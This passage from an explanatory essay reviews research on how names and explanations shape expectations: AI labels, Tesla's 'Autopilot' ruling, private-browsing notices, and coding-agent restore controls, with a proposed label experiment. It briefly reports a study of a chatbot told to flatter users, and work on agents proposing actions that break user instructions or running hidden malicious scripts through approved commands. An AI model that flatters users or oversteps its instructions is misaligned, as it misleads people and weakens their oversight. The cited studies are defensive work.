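Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, isolated the effect of the word more cleanly, in a project with samples of 397 and 622 people. The first study compared ten terms for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants rated properties such as complexity and competence with no other information about the system. The second study took written scenarios from earlier research, about tasks such as hiring and scheduling work, and changed only the term for the system.

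People saw a system as more complex and more competent when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called a "computer". In some situations, though, the AI label lowered their ratings of fairness and trust.

These terms, such as "robot" and "computer program", have different ordinary meanings. Terms that are closer in meaning may matter less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people online a text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three driving-assistance scenarios that were identical except for those terms. The groups gave similar answers on 11 of 13 measures, including how much they blamed the AI for a bad outcome and how confident they would feel driving with it. Those who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

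Testing 13 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold produces two or more false positives about 14% of the time, so those two differences may be due to chance. The small number of differences is more striking because each group had also read its own definition of the term. In another null result, from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic notice that a system was AI made no significant difference to how people perceived it.

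Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found that describing a mouse as AI-powered had a large effect on how well people expected to perform with it. They asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which they described in three ways: as a normal mouse, as a mouse with predictive AI, and as a mouse that used AI to respond to the student's body signals. Before each round, students predicted how well they would do compared with the other versions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.61 for the normal mouse and about 5.6 for each of the AI versions.

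The letters "AI" don't account for all of this difference, because the researchers also faked a connection to an AI service, including a setup error, and asked students to rest a hand on a sensor that measured nothing. The question also encouraged students to compare three versions they already knew about, which probably enlarged the difference. People who use an agent normally see one label for a restore, with no plainer version to compare it with.

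### Does the effect last once people use the product?

The students' higher expectations didn't improve their results. They missed 9.0% of targets with the normal mouse and 8.2% and 9.0% with the two supposed AI versions, and their ratings of workload and usability showed no reliable differences either. The AI didn't exist, yet most of the students told the interviewer they had noticed some support from it, and none suspected a trick.

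In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each did three tasks with one of six language models after seeing a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after use but didn't close. The page gave a release year and scores as well as a name, so this wasn't a test of the name alone.

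Describing the model as better or worse did not change the quality of people's work, but it did change how they used the model. In a task that involved inventing funny phrases from sets of letters, people who thought they had a better model submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording as people who thought they had a worse one. Their opinion of the model changed depending on whether it had seemed to meet their expectations and how confident they felt, not on the quality of their work. A restore that leaves a database unchanged without telling the user can therefore seem to have met expectations perfectly.

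In the Cadillac study, driving reduced the differences between the groups. Before the drive, for each of the eight situations they were asked about, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a collision. Afterwards, the groups differed on only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident, not because the AutonoDrive drivers had become more cautious. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

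Singer and Jenness suggest that the drive went well and rarely tested people's beliefs. They contrast the drive with an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read an accurate or inaccurate description of adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a car at a set speed and distance. Over three simulator trips in six weeks, people's beliefs about the system became more accurate. Those who had read the overstated description also lost trust and ended up trusting the system less than the others did.

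Beggiato and colleagues later followed 15 drivers over ten real trips. The drivers' understanding mostly settled after the fifth trip, or about three and a half hours of driving, but they tended to forget limitations they had read about and never encountered while driving. These studies suggest that use corrects a wrong belief only when something happens to contradict it. They tested descriptions rather than names, so they can't show how long the effect of a word lasts.

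### How California's case over "Autopilot" ended

Teoh's survey found that "Autopilot" misled drivers, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took a similar view in a case it brought against Tesla in November 2023. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing had used "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that couldn't drive the car without supervision. An administrative law judge found the terms misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

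The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

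Tesla complied with the ruling, but Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* reports that the company sued on 13 February to have it reversed. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV presented no evidence that California consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. There is no sign yet of a court decision.

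*Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes the judge's decision that the DMV can act against deceptive advertising without showing that it has deceived or harmed anyone. The ruling establishes that a regulator can object to a name even when accurate warnings accompany it, but it doesn't measure how many drivers the name misled. The DMV's announcements also contain no evidence that adding "Supervised" changed what drivers expect.

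### What carries over to checkpoints

Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on the term when they have little other information. Someone who built an app by chat and sees "Rollback to here" for the first time is in that position, and is probably in a hurry because the app has just broken. Teoh's drivers were in much the same position, since they had a name and no description. It is therefore reasonable to expect from the driving results that the label matters here too, although they don't show how much.

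A programmer who types `/rewind` every day has seen the menu many times and watched files change back. But they may not notice a settings file that didn't change back, because nothing on the screen has to draw attention to it, whereas a driver notices when the car drifts out of its lane. If the agent makes most of its changes with its editing tools, restores will usually appear to work completely. Practice could then make the programmer more confident in a wrong belief, as an uneventful trip gave drivers more faith in the car. No study has followed agent users long enough to check this.

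Surveys could exaggerate how much people rely on a name. Teoh's drivers lost nothing by giving a wrong answer on the phone, while someone about to discard an afternoon's work has a reason to read the documentation first. But a user who misunderstands a restore can come to harm just by leaving something unchecked.

The car names differ mainly in how capable they make the system sound, and Teoh found the clearest effect for the name that made it sound most capable. If the same pattern holds for checkpoints, "time travel" is more likely to inflate expectations than "restore", and replacing "rewind" with "rollback" might make little difference. Many checkpoint labels also leave out what will change back. None of these experiments compared a verb alone with the same verb followed by its object, so they don't directly show whether people would expect less from "Restore code" than from "Restore".

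## Do explanations beside a feature correct wrong expectations?

A company can keep a misleading name and put an explanation next to it. Browser makers have done this for years with private browsing, which Chrome calls Incognito, and researchers have tested whether the explanations work.

Private browsing, like restoring a checkpoint, has a short, reassuring name and only local effects. When the user closes the private windows, the browser deletes its own record of the session, including the history and cookies. It can't delete what websites, employers and internet providers have recorded, just as a restore can't remove an email from a team's inboxes. Downloaded files and new bookmarks also stay on the user's computer. Private browsing stops records from lasting, whereas a restore reverses changes, but users of either can mistake a local effect for a complete one.

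### Thirteen explanations of the same mode

In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested the text that browsers show when someone opens a private window. They recruited 460 people in the US through a website for paid online tasks and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each person read one of 13 explanations. Twelve came from Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Opera and Safari, with the browser's name changed to Onyx. The researchers wrote the thirteenth as a control, a deliberately vague assurance that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe".

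Participants then answered questions about twenty situations. In one, a man puts two items in an online shopping cart, closes the browser and reopens it. Participants had to say whether the items would still be there if he had used standard mode, and if he had used private mode. Asking about both helped separate mistakes about private browsing from general confusion about the web.

Most people were right about effects they could see on their own computer. For example, 97% knew that downloaded files would remain, and 95% knew that the history menu wouldn't list the pages Brian had visited. They did worse on things they couldn't see. These were the main ways in which they overestimated private mode:

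| Mistaken belief | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Google won't save searches made while signed in to a Google account | 56.3% |
| New bookmarks will disappear | 46.5% |
| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
| An employer can't track browsing on its own network | 37.0% |
| Private mode protects better against viruses | 27.1% |
| Websites can't see the computer's internet address | 25.2% |
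| The government can't track browsing | 22.6% |
| The internet provider can't track browsing | 22.0% |

The bookmark figure is probably too high, because a typing error made some participants think the question was about a different browser.

### Which explanations helped?

For 14 of the situations, the right answer was the same in every browser. People who read the control text got 10.4 of these right on average. Only two texts led to significantly higher scores, the one then used in desktop Chrome (11.1) and the one it had just replaced (11.3). Both described what the browser would delete, what it would keep and who could still see users' activity. Wu and colleagues suggest that these texts worked because they addressed mistakes people were likely to make.

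The overall scores weakly support that explanation. The improvement was only about one extra correct answer, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing twelve texts with the control. Brave and Firefox also told desktop users that employers and internet providers could still see their activity, yet their texts didn't score significantly better than the control. Safari's mobile text mentioned no limits, and its estimated benefit was nearly as large as Chrome's.

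The answers about employers give clearer evidence that stating a limit helps:

| Explanation | Mentions that employers can see activity | Readers who thought employers couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | 40.5% |
| Brave, desktop | Yes | 13.5% |
| Brave, mobile | No | 50.0% |
| Firefox, desktop | Yes | 17.1% |
| Firefox, mobile | No | 45.7% |

Firefox's mobile text also advertised "tracking protection" without explaining that the feature blocks certain trackers on websites. The researchers think this led people to expect protection from their employer and internet provider as well.

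The explanations seem to have corrected mainly the mistakes they addressed. None mentioned viruses, location or being signed in to an account, and mistakes about those didn't differ significantly between the texts. But six texts explained that the browser would keep new bookmarks, and this made no significant difference, perhaps because of the typing error.

An accurate statement could also cause a new mistake. Firefox told desktop users that it would save their downloads, which is true of the files but not of the browser's list of them. Among people who read this, 77.1% wrongly thought the list would be kept, compared with 32.4% of the control group. People who read Firefox's explanation were also significantly more confident in their answers than the control group, but they didn't score significantly better overall.

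People who did more of their browsing in private mode didn't score higher either. One participant had tested her belief that private mode stopped Google from recording a search. The search didn't appear later as a suggestion, so she concluded that she was right, although Google had probably recorded it. Someone who restores a checkpoint and sees the old version of their app could similarly make the mistake of concluding that its database was restored too.

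### What people infer from "private"

Wu and colleagues think the name causes some of these mistakes, which makes correcting them with explanations a "herculean task". Some participants reasoned from the word "private". One thought internet providers couldn't collect browsing history because tracking "would be a violation of privacy". Chrome's text may have encouraged this reasoning by telling people they could now "browse privately".

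The researchers suggest that browser makers consider changing the name. But the survey used the name "private browsing mode" for every participant, so it can't show whether people would make fewer mistakes under another name. A better name may also be hard to find. For *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, Abu-Salma and Livshits (2020) asked 25 people in London to suggest one. Everyone agreed that "private browsing" was misleading, but their suggestions included "useless" and "everything but private".

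### Why the explanations failed

Abu-Salma and Livshits also gave these 25 people a quiz on private browsing. The participants averaged 3.21 out of 7, although 17 of them had technical knowledge. After a 15-minute tutorial, they averaged 6.31 on the same quiz. The limits of private browsing evidently aren't too hard to understand, though the scores don't show how much the participants would remember a month later.

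The participants then criticised the explanations in Brave, Chrome and Firefox. Most said that none of them explained the main purpose of private browsing, which is to hide someone's activity from people who use the same device afterwards. Instead, the browsers listed the kinds of data they would delete. Before the tutorial, 21 of the 25 participants had never heard of a cookie or a temporary file, or didn't feel able to explain one.

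People also couldn't tell where or when the deletion happened. Sixteen objected to the statement that the browser "won't save" certain information, because it suggested that the company wouldn't keep it on its own servers. Earlier in the interviews, 12 people had wrongly said that the browser's maker couldn't learn what they did in private mode, and cited this kind of statement as the reason. Nineteen were unsure whether the deletion happened when they closed a tab, a window or the whole browser.

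Small choices of wording also affected what people expected. Chrome's warning that activity "might still be visible" to websites and employers suggested that private mode could sometimes hide it. Brave's claim that private tabs "vanish" led several people to think the information would also disappear from websites' servers.

These criticisms came from people who had just had a lesson on the subject. They show what informed readers found missing, but not which changes would help a newcomer.

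The misunderstandings affected what people did. All 19 participants who had used private mode had signed in to Google or YouTube while using it, wrongly believing that Google would no longer have their search history when they finished. Six tended to use private mode to visit malicious websites. One of them ignored the browser's warnings and opened the page in a private window because it "feels safer". Dix and colleagues expected people who trust undo to take similar risks.

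### When a help page worked better

The Brave browser offers an ordinary private mode and one that uses Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address from the websites they visit. In *When Brave Hurts Privacy*, Fehlhaber, Acar and colleagues tested whether Brave's own explanations helped people understand its modes. They recruited 283 people and kept 233 usable responses. Some participants saw the text Brave puts on a new tab, some saw material from its help pages, and others saw neither.

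The help material significantly improved people's answers. The new-tab text didn't, and in the ordinary private mode it made their answers significantly worse. Fehlhaber and colleagues recommend adding the help material to the new-tab text or using it instead.

Their short conference poster doesn't give average scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The researchers also showed participants the help material, while Brave's users would have to find it themselves. The result therefore supports the content of the help pages but not the decision to keep it there.

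### How Google changed the Incognito text

Google staff knew about this research. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), a Chrome engineer shared a study of users' misunderstandings in a 2018 chat and wrote, "We need to stop calling it Incognito and stop using a Spy Guy icon," referring to the icon of a hat and glasses. TechSpot's *Court documents allege Google cultivated privacy misconceptions of Chrome's Incognito mode* gives two figures from the study, 56.3% and 37%, which match the results on Google searches and employers in the table above.

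These remarks became public through a lawsuit that Chrome users filed in June 2020 over Google's collection of private browsing data. *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024) also quotes an email in which Google's marketing chief complained to its chief executive about "really fuzzy, hedging language that is almost more damaging". The users' lawyers wrote the motion, and Google disputes how they describe the facts.

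The settlement gave Google until 31 March 2024 to rewrite its explanations, but users received no damages, Fortune (2024) reported. According to PC Gamer's *Google cops to what we all knew anyway*, Google changed "browse privately" to "browse more privately" and added a sentence saying that Incognito "won't change how data is collected" by websites and the services they use, "including Google". Google kept the name Incognito. The new sentence was still on the Incognito page in August 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Incognito mode is a total lie*.

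No published study seems to have tested whether the change corrected anyone's beliefs. The results on employers suggest that naming Google could help, since more than half of the 2018 participants thought Google wouldn't save their searches. But the added sentence doesn't mention being signed in, so some users may still think private mode changes what Google saves to their account. Google's help page *Browse in Incognito mode* has more detail but still says that websites and employers "may be able to observe" users' activity, a hedge similar to the "might" that participants disliked.

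### Changing beliefs without changing behaviour

Someone could read the new text, learn that Google collects data in Incognito and carry on as before. A corrected belief changes behaviour only if the person remembers it at the right moment, thinks it applies to them and is willing to act differently.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, from June 2026, describes an experiment that measured both what people thought of a chatbot and how it influenced them. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement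 that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares the two groups that saw a warning with the group that saw no label. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary, and a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | Warning | Warning with harms | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 | Yes |
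| How objective the chatbot seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 | No |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 | No |

The warnings made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot but had little effect on what they thought about their own conflict. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because people's belief that they were in the right changed almost as much as how objective they found the chatbot. The contrast is clearer for their willingness to repair the conflict, which barely changed.

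The experiment also did not measure behaviour. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", but nobody checked whether they apologised.

The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't reduce. They also suggest that people may accept a general warning but assume it is about someone else. The first suggestion has little to do with checkpoints, but the second could apply more widely. For example, a programmer could read that a restore doesn't reverse shell commands and assume that the agent hadn't run any.

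### What this suggests for checkpoints

No published experiment seems to have tested an explanation beside an agent's restore control, so applying these findings to checkpoints is an inference.

The biggest problem is probably that the explanations aren't where people make the choice. Someone choosing "Restore code" in Claude Code doesn't see the page that describes its limits. The researchers in the 2018 study told people to read the text and let them reopen it at any time, but even with the best explanation, people got about one answer in five wrong. Firefox later added a link to a page about common myths, but Abu-Salma and Livshits doubted that users would have time to read it. Someone whose app has just broken will probably have even less patience for documentation.

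If the Brave result applies here, companies may already have useful explanations in their documentation and need to put them where people make the decision. But a short note would probably correct only the belief it addressed. Telling users that a rollback does not change the database could correct that belief and still leave them thinking that a rollback stops a test server. It might strengthen the belief about the server if they took the database to be the only exception, much as Firefox's readers drew too broad a conclusion from a true statement about downloads. Terms such as "subagent" and "shell command" may also mean as little to people who build apps by chat as "cookie" did to the people in London.

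Users also have to act on what they learn. A shop owner might know that the rollback left the database unchanged and still forget to check the orders. A message about what has just happened may be harder to dismiss than a general warning, and Wu and colleagues suggested in-context notices as an idea for future browser research. Claude Code's warning about skipped linked files is one such message. A similar warning for shell commands would be harder to produce, because Claude Code doesn't record the changes they make.

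## What would a more precise label say, and how could it be tested?

A company could put more information on the restore control, or show it before and after a restore. In the earlier example, the agent shortens `signup.html` with its editing tool, a shell command changes `settings.json`, a subagent edits `help.md`, the agent emails the team, and the user corrects a phone number in `signup.html`. The table gives the wording that five designs might show that user for a restore in Claude Code. Only the wording in the first row is real.

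| Design | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Verb with its object | "Restore code" |
| List of what returns and what doesn't | "Returns: files changed with Claude's editing tools. Stays: changes made by commands or subagents, emails, databases." |
| Preview | The lines of `signup.html` that will change, including the phone number |
| Report afterwards | "Restored `signup.html`. Changes made by 1 command and 1 subagent remain." |
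| Mark on each action | "Can't be undone", beside the email as the agent sends it |

### A verb with its object

Claude Code's menu has options to restore code, conversation or both. It also offers "Summarize from here" and "Summarize up to here", which shorten part of the conversation without changing any files, and "Never mind", which goes back to the list of messages.

Separate options for code and conversation could keep people from thinking that the two always go back together, but people can't tell from the label "Restore conversation" that the agent will lose its record of the email.

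"Code" is still a poor description of what a restore brings back. `settings.json` and `help.md` are part of the project, but they stay changed. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, a restore also doesn't undo creating, moving or deleting folders. "Restore files Claude edited" would be closer, but a user could reasonably think that Claude edited `settings.json` when it ran the command.

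A label that names one object can also distract people from what happens to another. When a Cursor user edits an earlier message, one option is "Continue without reverting". Cursor explains in the forum thread *Preserve both versions when resubmitting* that this option keeps the files but clears the later messages, which the label doesn't mention.

Claude Code's menu hides the code options when there are no tracked edits to reverse. This prevents users from choosing a code restore that would do nothing, but they also can't tell whether the agent changed no files or changed them only through commands. A greyed-out option with a reason, such as "No saved edits. Commands may have changed files", would solve that problem. When the options do appear, though, users may still assume that Claude Code saved every change.

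### A list of what returns and what doesn't

The *Snapshots* help page for OpenCode, another coding agent, has one of the clearest lists of what is and isn't captured. Its table shows whether the agent captures each kind of content and gives an example. According to the table, the agent doesn't capture files that Git ignores, new files over 2 MiB, files outside the active folder, databases or running processes.

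A list like this could correct several wrong beliefs at once, but OpenCode's appears in its documentation, not beside the `/undo` command. It also describes kinds of change in general, so a user who reads that `/undo` leaves databases as they are still has to know whether the agent changed one.

### A preview before restoring

Cline, an agent for code editors, has a "Compare" button that opens a line-by-line view of what changed at a checkpoint. Cline suggests looking at it before deciding whether to restore. In the example, comparing the current `signup.html` with the saved copy would show that a restore removes the corrected phone number. According to Google's *Rewind*, Gemini CLI previews only the number of files changed, which wouldn't show that the phone number would be lost.

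OpenCode lets users try a restore before committing to it. `/undo` puts the old files back, and users can reverse this with `/redo` until they send the next message, though doing so can overwrite edits made in between. Roo Code, another coding agent, asks for confirmation only when a restore will also remove later messages, because that removal can't be undone.

A preview could stop people from losing work they want to keep. It helps less with changes that the restore will miss, because it doesn't list them. Someone who sees only `signup.html` listed might conclude that the agent changed nothing else.

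### A report afterwards

If Claude Code skips linked files, it displays "Restored the code, but skipped N files". The user learns that the restore was incomplete but not which files to fix. Anthropic says the names appear in a debug log, which the user has to turn on before restoring. Without the warning, a user would probably assume everything had been restored, even if `settings.json` and `help.md` hadn't.

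Copilot's terminal version reports how many files it restored and notes any it skipped. According to GitHub's main text, it skips a file if the contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, for example because the user has edited it. In that case, the user can tell from the note that both their own edit and the agent's are still there. Command Code, another terminal agent, directs users to an error message that identifies the file it failed to restore.

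A report that appears after the restore can't save the phone number unless the product can reverse the restore. It can still help with changes the restore left in place, such as those in `settings.json`, because the user can correct them by hand.

### A mark on each action

A mark beside each action would tell the user about the email when the agent sends it, or beforehand if the agent has to ask permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' requests for permission. They propose that these requests show whether and how the user can roll the action back, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. They didn't test the proposal.

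Marks would need a small set of terms with fixed meanings. Waghmare and Sufi's five reversibility classes are one candidate. The examples and plain wording in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Definition | Example | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | None |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent's user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | "Can be restored" |
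| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | "Can be offset for £10" |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing the user's own access to a database | "Needs an administrator to reverse" |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the consequence | Emailing the team | "Can't be undone" |

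If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The system can treat a change as R1 because of a backup only if it confirms that the backup exists before the agent acts.

Waghmare and Sufi also built a registry that assigns a class to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. MCP already lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these don't describe how to recover. When the researchers converted the hints into classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

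The registry isn't ready to supply labels. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than the registry indicated and six as more reversible. Most of the ratings began as AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches, so Waghmare and Sufi don't present the 50.7% as an accuracy rate or as agreement between independent reviewers.

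The match also varied greatly by class:

| Registry class | Ratings | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, but these classes are rare in the registry, so weighting each class by its real size would raise the overall match to about 74%. However, there was only one match in R1, which is more worrying for a label because a user who sees "Can be restored" may stop checking.

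Some disagreements came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change. A mark based only on the tool's name would be wrong in some circumstances. The registry puts saving a Git commit in R1, but in a test during an unfinished merge of two versions, the documented undo lost Git's record of the merge.

The classes also describe whether recovery is possible, but not whether a particular restore command performs it. A user with a Git copy of `settings.json` could restore the file, so the change might count as R1 even though Claude Code's restore does not reverse it. A mark would need to be as specific as "This checkpoint will restore it" or "Restore this with Git".

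### Objections to more precise labels

People may not read a longer label. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they skim permission requests, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. This is a good reason to keep the label to a few words and put the list underneath. However, people may read a restore menu more carefully, because they open it to change something, whereas permission requests interrupt them.

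There is also some evidence that people use extra information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an agent proposed. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
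|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fullest screens roughly halved unsafe approvals but took twice as long to use. The last two rows compare two ways of arranging the same facts, and the difference between them may be due to chance. The volunteers knew their job was to review requests, so they probably read more carefully than someone in a hurry.

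Even people who read warnings at first may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. According to Hyrax's account of the company's data, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the data to argue for replacing manual review with an automatic check. But Salerno and colleagues also found that a third of practitioners had become less careful over time. Knowing about the risks may not help much either. Most developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but those who did were no more careful when approving actions.

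Designers could respond by showing a warning only when a restore leaves something changed. That may keep the warning from becoming routine, as one shown after every restore soon would. The marks shouldn't all be requests for approval, either. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than under a simple rule that separated reading from writing. An "Emails sent: can't be undone" line in the restore menu would remind the user without stopping the agent.

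A harder problem is that a product can't list effects it didn't record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that builds a program and runs a malicious script hidden in one of the program's components. The approval request shows an ordinary build command, with no sign that the script will read a private key and change the user's settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products show previews of file edits, while most requests to run a command show only the command. Users therefore get less information about changes made by commands, which are the changes a restore is most likely to miss.

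But a product can tell users that its list is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to return "unknown" when evidence was missing, instead of treating the action as safe. Claude Code's conversation contains the commands that the agent ran, so its menu could show "Claude ran 4 commands after this point. Any changes they made will stay", without identifying those changes. This label would be wrong if a command changed a file that an editing tool had already modified, because Claude Code does restore those files.

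Closing the gaps might be better still. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes, including those made by commands, until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

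This objection is right about files. Restoring `settings.json` is more useful than warning that it will stay changed, and a sandbox snapshot could also restore running programs. But wider coverage can remove more of the user's own work, and it doesn't recall emails or payments. It may also lead people to rely on the restore more. In the user study for *Task-State Governance*, 11 of 37 participants used rollback in a system with better recovery controls, compared with two in a version they controlled by chat. The average trust rating was also higher, at 5.54 compared with 4.36. The study doesn't show that this trust was misplaced, but users will come across a restore's gaps less often when there are fewer of them.

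What a checkpoint covers can also change while its label stays the same. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions described a Copilot rewind that restored the whole workspace, including the user's own edits. The current main text limits the rewind to files that Copilot changed. The boxed warning contradicts this and is probably left over from the older version. A product could avoid such mistakes by generating its coverage list from what each checkpoint recorded.

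### An experiment on labels and explanations

The following experiment is the author's own illustration, and nobody has run it. It would test whether a more precise label changes what people expect, whether an explanation has the same effect, and whether either changes what people let an agent do.

The researchers would randomly assign people to six groups, one for each combination of three labels and two explanation conditions:

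- The label is "Rewind", "Restore" or "Restore files edited by the agent".
- The space below the label is empty or contains this explanation: "Returns files changed with the agent's editing tool to their earlier contents. Does not reverse changes made by commands or changes to databases."

In every group, the control would restore files the way Claude Code's "Restore code" does and leave the conversation unchanged. Half the participants would be programmers and half people who have built an app by chat, with both kinds divided evenly across the groups.

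Each participant would watch the same five-minute session, in which an invented agent works on a sign-up form. The restore control would stay visible throughout. The session would contain these ten changes:

| Change | After the restore |
|---|---|
| The agent shortens `signup.html` with its editing tool | Goes back |
| The agent creates `thanks.html` with its editing tool | Goes back, so the file disappears |
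| A command changes `settings.json` | Stays |
| A subagent edits `help.md` | Stays |
| The user corrects a phone number in `signup.html` | Goes back, so the correction disappears |
| The user edits `about.html`, which the agent never changed | Stays |
| The agent adds a column to a remote database | Stays |
| The agent emails the team | Stays sent |
| The agent starts a test server | Stays running |
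| The conversation gets longer | Stays |

The agent would then make two requests in random order: to run a command that deletes old sign-ups from the remote database, and to rewrite every page with its editing tool. The restore can reverse only the page rewrite. Participants could approve or refuse each request, and would earn a small bonus if the app and its records were intact at the end.

Measuring both matters because a label could reduce risky approvals simply by making people refuse everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a similar method. It had a simulated agent go beyond the user's request, then measured how much of this people blocked and how many required actions went ahead.

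After making these decisions, participants would predict whether each of the ten changes would go back or stay, and rate how sure they were. Asking earlier could make them think about the restore's limits before deciding on the requests. The list of changes would remain on the screen so that participants' errors reflected what they expected the restore to do, not what they had forgotten.

The main comparison would be between "Rewind" and "Restore files edited by the agent", both without an explanation. The main outcome would be the share of people who wrongly expect the database column to disappear. Suppose this share is 50% with "Rewind" and 35% with the longer label. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs n people:

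n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 ≈ 167

In the first line, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Rounding up to 170 people per group gives 1,020 in all. The 50% is a guess, so the researchers should run a small pilot first.

Testing all ten beliefs separately would produce more false positives. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten would prevent this but require about 280 people in each group. Detecting a 15-point difference in the label's effect between people with and without the explanation would also require about twice the original number of people.

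Before collecting any data, the researchers should write down how they would interpret the possible results:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The longer label reduces the wrong belief about the database and approvals of the deletion, but not approvals of the page rewrite | Rename the control |
| "Restore" does no better than "Rewind", but the longer label does | Add the object, since changing the verb isn't enough |
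| The labels differ only when there is no explanation | Keep the name and put an explanation beside it |
| Predictions improve, but approvals of the deletion don't fall | The new name is more accurate but doesn't make people more careful |
| With the longer label, more people expect `settings.json` to go back | Don't use this wording, because people count commands as edits |
| The labels produce similar predictions and approvals | Spend the effort on coverage or explanations instead |

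With 170 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two labels would be about 11 percentage points either way. A difference close to zero would count against a large effect but couldn't rule out a small one.

The explanation leaves out subagents, emails, the test server and the user's own edits. Comparing people's predictions about these with their predictions about commands and databases would show whether a short note corrects expectations only about the things it mentions, as the private browsing results suggest. It would also show whether the note makes people more confident that everything else will be restored.

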